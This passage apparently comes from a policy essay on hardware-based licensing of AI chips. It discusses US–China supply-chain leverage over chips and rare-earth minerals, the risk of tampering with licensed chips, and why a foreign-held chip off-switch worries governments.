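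The United States has the opposite advantage, because its companies design the chips that most other countries want, but it does not control the whole supply chain. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, two of the three makers of the memory they need are South Korean, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. These three countries could in principle deny the United States new chips, but they would be very reluctant to try.

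China is better placed to put pressure on the United States, through minerals. Freedom Bunker puts China's share at 91 per cent of rare-earth refining and 94 per cent of magnet production. In November 2026 Trump said the United States would catch up within ten months, which the same report calls too optimistic. Beijing warned of countermeasures over Washington's mid-November limits on renting chips abroad, but extended its suspension of the minerals ban a week later. It may have been saving the threat for the January deadline. Losing the minerals would hurt American manufacturers of all kinds, but would not stop a training run on chips already in place.

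### Tampering

The owner of a licensed chip has physical access to it and may try to make it run without permission. Firmware licensing is vulnerable to physical attacks, though Petrie expects them to require expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. His hardware design would make attacks harder still, because an attacker would have to defeat most of the security blocks on every chip without damaging the circuits they control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* expresses doubt that blocks as small as he proposes would have room for all the protections they need.

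A government has better laboratories than a smuggler, but it still could not easily alter a large cluster one chip at a time. It would do better to tamper with the design or manufacture of a whole series, a particular worry when one of the parties makes the chips. Petrie proposes that outsiders audit the design and take apart a sample of finished chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that licensing does not need to withstand a determined state, provided tampering leaves traces inspectors can find, as with the seals and cameras that nuclear inspectors use. That standard is reasonable while inspectors have access. If a state expels them and works on its chips openly, everyone knows it has broken the agreement, but the chips may eventually run again.

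### The off-switch as a threat

Many governments would see a foreign off-switch as a danger, because whoever held the keys could shut down a country's AI services in a crisis, along with any companies, hospitals or armed forces that depended on them. A key-holder could also demand trade concessions in return for its signature. The fear is realistic, since Washington and Beijing already use export controls to bargain. The nuclear inspectorate, the usual model for an AI agency, works by consent and cannot turn off a reactor from abroad. Petrie adds that each licence request would send about ten kilobytes out of the data centre, which could worry the operators of secret sites, and that losing every copy of a key would permanently disable the chips.

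One reply is to share control so that no single government can stop the chips. This suits a small country that would otherwise depend on Washington. It works poorly between the United States and China when both must sign, because either can then stop the other's chips by refusing. That power makes the penalty both hard to block and threatening. Requiring several refusals would remove the danger, but neither government could then penalise the other alone.

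Longer licences would give a government time to negotiate before its chips stopped, but those chips could also perform 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. Another option is to exempt military systems and ordinary services and license only the large clusters suited to training. But the owner of an exempt cluster might use it for training, so inspectors would need access to the sites a government most wants to keep private.

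Supporters can also argue that each side could shut down the other's chips, so neither would lightly refuse to renew the licences. This argument is strongest when both have about as much to lose. Epoch attributes only about 5.5 per cent of frontier chips to China, so a general shutdown would probably stop far more American computing than Chinese. American companies would press their government hard not to give Beijing that power.

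The objection is weaker for a country that could not get the chips otherwise. Petrie suggests that licensing might let manufacturers sell to customers whom export controls now exclude, and such a customer may prefer a chip with a foreign off-switch to no chip. China might accept licensed American chips, but it would still have strong reason to keep building its own.
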